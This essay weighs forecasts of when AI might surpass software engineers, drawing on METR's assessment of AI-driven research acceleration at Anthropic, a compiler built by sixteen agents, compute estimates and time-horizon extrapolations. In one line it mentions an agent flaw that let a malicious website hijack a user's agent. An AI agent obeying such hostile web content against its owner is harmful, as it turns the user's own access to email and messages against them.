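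A better test is whether the company's products improve faster. METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models for the work.

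METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

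METR's best guess was that perhaps 80% of this speed-up came from AI. If that is right, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, rather than 1.9 times. METR could not test this directly, because that would require a second Anthropic doing the same research without Claude. The company's computing power and methods changed over the same period, and METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

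METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR about bottlenecks, which matter most for whether the gains will continue. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they read the evidence wishfully.

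Anthropic's own statements show why an outside check was worth having. In a document published in August, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A company has reasons to overstate this number, to impress investors and customers, and to understate it, to stay below the warning levels in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed one of these levels.

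By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google, although agents are automating some parts of it and people remain involved. Anthropic may really be ahead, or the two companies may be measuring different things.

The assessment at Anthropic is useful evidence about software engineering because the software that trains a large model is a real system that many people change all the time. If agents were damaging it unnoticed, the models would probably not be improving twice as fast. However, expert engineers run the system and can repair what the agents get wrong, and a year is a short time in the life of a codebase.

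### A C compiler written by sixteen agents

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler for the programming language C in about 100,000 lines of Rust code. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The model use cost just under $20,000, which would pay for about five weeks of work by an engineer who costs $200,000 a year.

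Carlini let the agents write the compiler and concentrated on the setup they worked in. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by putting a small file in a shared folder, so that no other agent would do the same job. No agent was in charge, and each usually picked whichever problem seemed most obvious. Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem.

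Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents tried to compile Linux, the operating system. Linux's core is one enormous program, so all sixteen agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then brought in GCC, an established compiler that people have developed since the 1980s. GCC compiled most of Linux's files, and the new compiler compiled only a random selection. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so the agents could work on different faults at the same time. In Brooks's terms, Carlini, not the agents, had found a way to divide the job into independent subtasks.

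The finished compiler could build several large databases and a working Linux for three families of processor, and it passed about 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. It also had serious gaps. It relied on GCC for one small part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own versions of two companion tools were still faulty. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations without much success. The agents in Deng and colleagues' milestone tests, which included the same model, had much the same trouble.

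Oren Eini, who leads the database company RavenDB, judges the compiler most harshly in *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*. He calls it an impressive feat of engineering but a proof of concept that nobody would want to use, because its output is slow and users can't trust it. Slowness alone would not worry him in a young project, since the developers could work on it next. He objects mainly that many of the faults lie deep in the architecture and need a very different approach. He thinks making it fit for production would take so much work that the total effort would be about the same as writing a production compiler directly.

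Eini gives no figures for that last estimate, which also depends on the model used, and Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.6 several times since. Like Eini, Carlini said the compiler could not yet replace a real one. On cost and speed, the agents did something that very few engineers could do in five weeks. But "surpass" here refers to quality, and in that the agents fell far short of the people who built GCC, though those people had decades.

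The project was also unusually well suited to agents. C has a written standard and large collections of existing tests, and the agents could use GCC to find the right answer in any doubtful case. The source code of several compilers is public, so the model had very probably learned from it, even though the agents had no internet access while they worked. The library's booking system, by contrast, has no standard and no finished version to copy.

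### After the launch

Serious problems with a project may emerge only after it makes news. Also in February 2026, the internet company Cloudflare announced that it had used AI to rebuild Next.js, a widely used framework for making websites, in a week. Cloudflare called the new version, vinext, highly experimental, but some customers were already using it for live sites. Eini reports that within days people found several critical security holes. The developers of Next.js had already fixed some of the same holes in the original.

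New software often has security holes, as Eini concedes, but the copied holes are more revealing. A framework that has been in use for years contains many small corrections, each made after something went wrong, and a rebuilt version can pass every test without them. Naur had a similar complaint about programmers who work on a program without knowing why it is the way it is. Eini says agents have made new code almost free, but a line that someone has reviewed, or that has survived years of use, is worth as much as before.

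OpenClaw has a slightly longer record. It connects an AI model to its owner's email, messages and notes, and first appeared in November 2025 under another name. About three months later it had a great many users and roughly half a million lines of code, most of it written by AI. People were still adding to it and repairing it, so software written mostly by AI can at least stay in use for that long. It also had a flaw that let a malicious website take control of a user's agent. To judge whether OpenClaw's code is maintainable, we would need to know how much work each later change took and how often one broke something else, but nobody has published those figures.

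NanoClaw, a rival to OpenClaw, has about 500 lines of code. When a user wants to connect it to a new messaging service, an AI model adds the connection to that user's copy, sometimes by writing new code. This leaves far less shared code to maintain, but it makes every copy a little different. OpenClaw's developers can fix a security hole once for everybody, whereas in NanoClaw the same hole might exist in only some copies, and Eini sees no good way to fix them all. An agent could inspect and repair each copy cheaply, but it would have to be trusted to maintain, alone, a program that no other person or machine has seen.

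## From "eventually" to a date

An existence proof sets no limit on how long it will take to build a machine that does the same thing. Factories that fix nitrogen came about thirty years after the existence proof, powered flight took thousands of years, and we are still waiting for fusion power. Human engineers would be just as skilled today whether machines were going to surpass them in two years or in two hundred.

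Predicting a date requires a further premise about the resources required or the speed of progress. Researchers have tried to derive one from the computation a brain performs while it learns, the much larger amount evolution needed to produce brains, and the rate at which AI has been improving.

### Thirty years of a brain's computation

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many basic arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. The method he trusted most counts signals between neurons. Roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and he allowed 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and saw a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.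 Neuroscientists have no consensus on the figure.

By the age of thirty, an engineer has had time to train and gain some experience, and has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the engineer's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. AI companies have already used more than that to train a single model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The Grok 4 figure is 500 times the engineer's total. It also exceeds 10²⁶, the total implied by the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. Companies rarely publish these figures for their newest models, whose training runs may well be larger.

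GPT-4's training used at least that much computation, yet GPT-4 could reliably do only tasks that take a person minutes. That much computation is therefore not enough by itself, and the calculation doesn't give a date. It does weaken one reason to expect a long wait, that nobody can afford enough computing power. Computing power could still be too expensive if the brain's work needed 10²¹ operations a second, because thirty years would then come to 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times as many as Grok 4's training used.

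Carlsmith warned against inferring a date from his estimate. Enough hardware is no use without the right software, which might be very hard to create. Training a system also takes far more computation than running it. One of his examples, an image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

### How much a learner has to read

Models also need far more examples than people do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day encounters about 330 million by the age of thirty. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, about 34,000 times as many. The figure of 30,000 words a day is a guess, but even at 100,000 the ratio would be about 10,000. The gap is smaller in Go. A professional who played five games a day for thirty years would play about 55,000, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million,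 and a bigger version trained on 29 million.

The brain learns language from a tiny fraction of the text that models use. One could conclude that much better training methods are possible. One could also conclude that language models lack some ingredient that brains have, and that more text won't supply it. Both could be true, since the missing ingredient may be a better method. People disagree about whether models can reach human level without it.

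Part of the gap may come from what people learn without words. LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from all its text. But people blind from birth learn to talk and to program, so sight can't be essential. Evolution is another possible source, since a newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. That is too little to store anything like the knowledge in a large model, but plenty for a good learning procedure. If evolution did supply such a procedure, it could be compact, though it might still be hard to find.

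In software, how much a model is held back by needing many examples depends on the task. Where a computer can produce and score its own practice, the model can practise more, as AlphaGo Zero did. A human engineer may learn a lasting lesson from one upgrade that she put off too long. If a model needs thousands of such cases, its developers have to find them in old projects or simulate them. This is a reason to expect machines to surpass people at coding well before long-term design.

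### What evolution spent

Developers might also have to reproduce some of what evolution did before any child started to learn. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing power needed to rerun evolution. They assumed about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, a deliberately high figure that allows about 10²⁴ for insects and the rest for other animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations a second, and fitting a billion years of evolution into one year multiplies the required speed by 10⁹. The total is 10³⁷ operations a second for a year. Allowing for simpler and more detailed models gives a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶ operations a second.

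An engineer could skip most of this, because much of natural selection acted on things like immune systems and evolution was not a search for intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and any date would depend almost entirely on that number.

Without a usable estimate of the resources evolution needed, the evolutionary argument rests on the simpler idea that a blind process produced intelligence, so it can't be all that hard. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this reasoning faces an observation selection effect. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. Since that observation was certain on both hypotheses, it can't favour one over the other. So our existence proves that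 evolution can produce intelligence, but by itself it is little evidence of how easy that was.

How much this weakens the evolutionary argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, by which your own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers like you. There would be vastly more such observers if intelligence evolved easily, so on this view the argument is safe. Shulman and Bostrom admit that such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. Other philosophers accept only the self-sampling assumption, by which you should reason as if you were a random one of the observers who actually exist. Our existence is then no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, and we have to look at the details of evolution on Earth.

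Some of those details are encouraging. Octopuses have good memories and use tools, although our last common ancestor with them was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. We would be here whether or not octopuses had become clever, so the selection effect can't explain their intelligence. It could still hide a lucky step that we share with them, such as the first neurons.

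Timing also suggests how many extremely unlikely steps led to humans. If burglars each have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, those who succeed must have opened every lock within the hour, even one that takes a million years on average. For the successful burglars, the very hard locks each take about the same time, and about that much time is left at the end. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left, which suggests only a handful of extremely unlikely steps in the four or five billion years so far. At most one of them is likely to fall in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

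Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely. The same is true for programming. Only a species with some programmers would wonder whether machines could replace them, but a few thousand would have been enough to raise the question, and tens of millions of people have learned the skill. So programming isn't a rare accident, given a human brain. But we can't tell from this whether engineers starting with a computer need ten years or a thousand to build something with comparable abilities.

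### Extending METR's trend

A trend does give dates. If the time horizon is now *h* and doubles every *d* months, it will reach *H* after *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, and a working year is about 2,000. From November's 27 hours, a one-month horizon is 2.6 doublings away and a one-year horizon is 6.2.

| 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
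|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9 months (about September 2027) | 18 months (about June 2028) |
| One working year | 22 months (about October 2028) | 43 months (about July 2030) |

The faster rate is METR's latest estimate, and the slower one is a doubling every 196 days, METR's (2026) figure for 2019 to 2025. In its original straight-line forecast, METR predicted a one-month horizon in 2030.

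These dates are for succeeding at test tasks half the time. If we start instead from the 12-minute horizon at 80% success that Naam derived for OpenAI's own research, a working month is 9.7 doublings away, which takes until late 2029 at the faster rate and mid-2032 at the slower one. Requiring 80% success on real work therefore delays the milestone by two to four years. This assumes that horizons on real work double as fast as they do in tests, but the real-work horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October.

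The recent pace may not last, either. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. It is now about 110. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data and found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, predicted best overall. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. If the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, part of the speed-up may be temporary, because developers can't keep multiplying their spending on reinforcement learning as quickly once it makes up most of the training budget.

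Progress could also speed up further. A system that could do any job a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach. METR considers this a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting at 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite in 36 months. If each took 5% less, that would take 72 months. Very small differences in recent data therefore lead to very different dates. METR reports that in one prominent forecasting model, changing a parameter of this kind can move the predicted date of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.

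That model comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful for coding that the leading developer would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. They say it is unclear what horizon that requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

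Horizons also become harder to interpret as they get longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth therefore came from crossing an easy stretch. Nobody has enough tasks to know whether there is another easy stretch, or a hard one, between 27 and 2,000 hours.

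There may also be few tasks that really take a year. Cotra argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that most big software projects are many shorter jobs put together. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some might manage the others, and together they might finish projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. Carlini's agents needed him to find a way to divide their work on the compiler. Even so, a year-long project might not require a one-year horizon on METR's tests, or that horizon might not be enough if the project depended on talking to users.

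### Forecasts from 2026

The AI Futures Project now gives some of the earliest dates. In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, a company with this AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

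The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they take to imply that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a less than 4% chance. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

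That relies heavily on one estimate. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and says much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues have not worked out why their model was wrong. The agreement between their methods is less reassuring than it looks, because several rely on the same recent months at the same company. Still, if AI is speeding up AI research that much, a forecast that extends the old pace will give too late a date.

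A much larger panel expects a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that

- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job; and
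- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' probability reaches 50% in about 2057 instead of 2050.

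The panel's median expert also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Chalmers was more careful in 2010. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

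Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, tried to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Drawing on Carlsmith's work, she considered several possible requirements for training, from about 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime to about 10⁴¹ for evolution, and estimated when somebody could afford each one. Her median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later. The forecast depended heavily on how much weight she gave each requirement, because they spanned 17 orders of magnitude.

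Recent short-range forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert on the same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This happened in 2026. In the spring survey, experts predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a horizon of 3.1 hours.

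Progress has also sometimes been slower than expected. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. In March 2026, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it, but the figure in November was 27 hours. She also thought a 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 was about right, and it had not happened by early December.

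### Definitions or evidence?

The headline dates of 2027 and 2050 are for different milestones, which explains some of the gap between them. The panel's experts gave 2030 for eight-hour software tasks and 2050 for AGI, while its superforecasters gave 2028 and 2047. Changing the milestone moved each group's date by about twenty years.

But definitions can't explain most of the disagreement between the two groups. Being better than top experts at virtually all tasks is harder than outperforming 90th-percentile professionals at most of their tasks. Lifland and colleagues gave the harder milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of the easier one by 2039. The panel's limit on cost and the wait for half its members to agree might explain a few years of the gap. The panel also answered six months earlier, before METR's assessment of Anthropic and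 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so some members may have changed their forecasts since.

The remaining disagreement is about evidence, and it divides the panel too. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. More test results may not settle the disagreement, because people who accept the same measurements still disagree about what they imply. For this reason, METR (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical developments. The most important disagreement may be the one Newsroom America reports, over how far progress on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to work that is harder to score. People who expect it to carry over quickly can extend METR's trend to most of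 software engineering, while those who don't will expect a long gap between agents that write code well and agents that can decide what to build.

None of these forecasts is about AI surpassing engineers in quality over the life of a system. The Automated Coder comes closest, but a company could prefer AI to its engineers because the AI is faster and cheaper, while its researchers and managers still decide what to build. A firm that replaced its engineers in 2027 would not have five years of evidence about the new code until 2032, though replaying the histories of old projects might be a good enough substitute.
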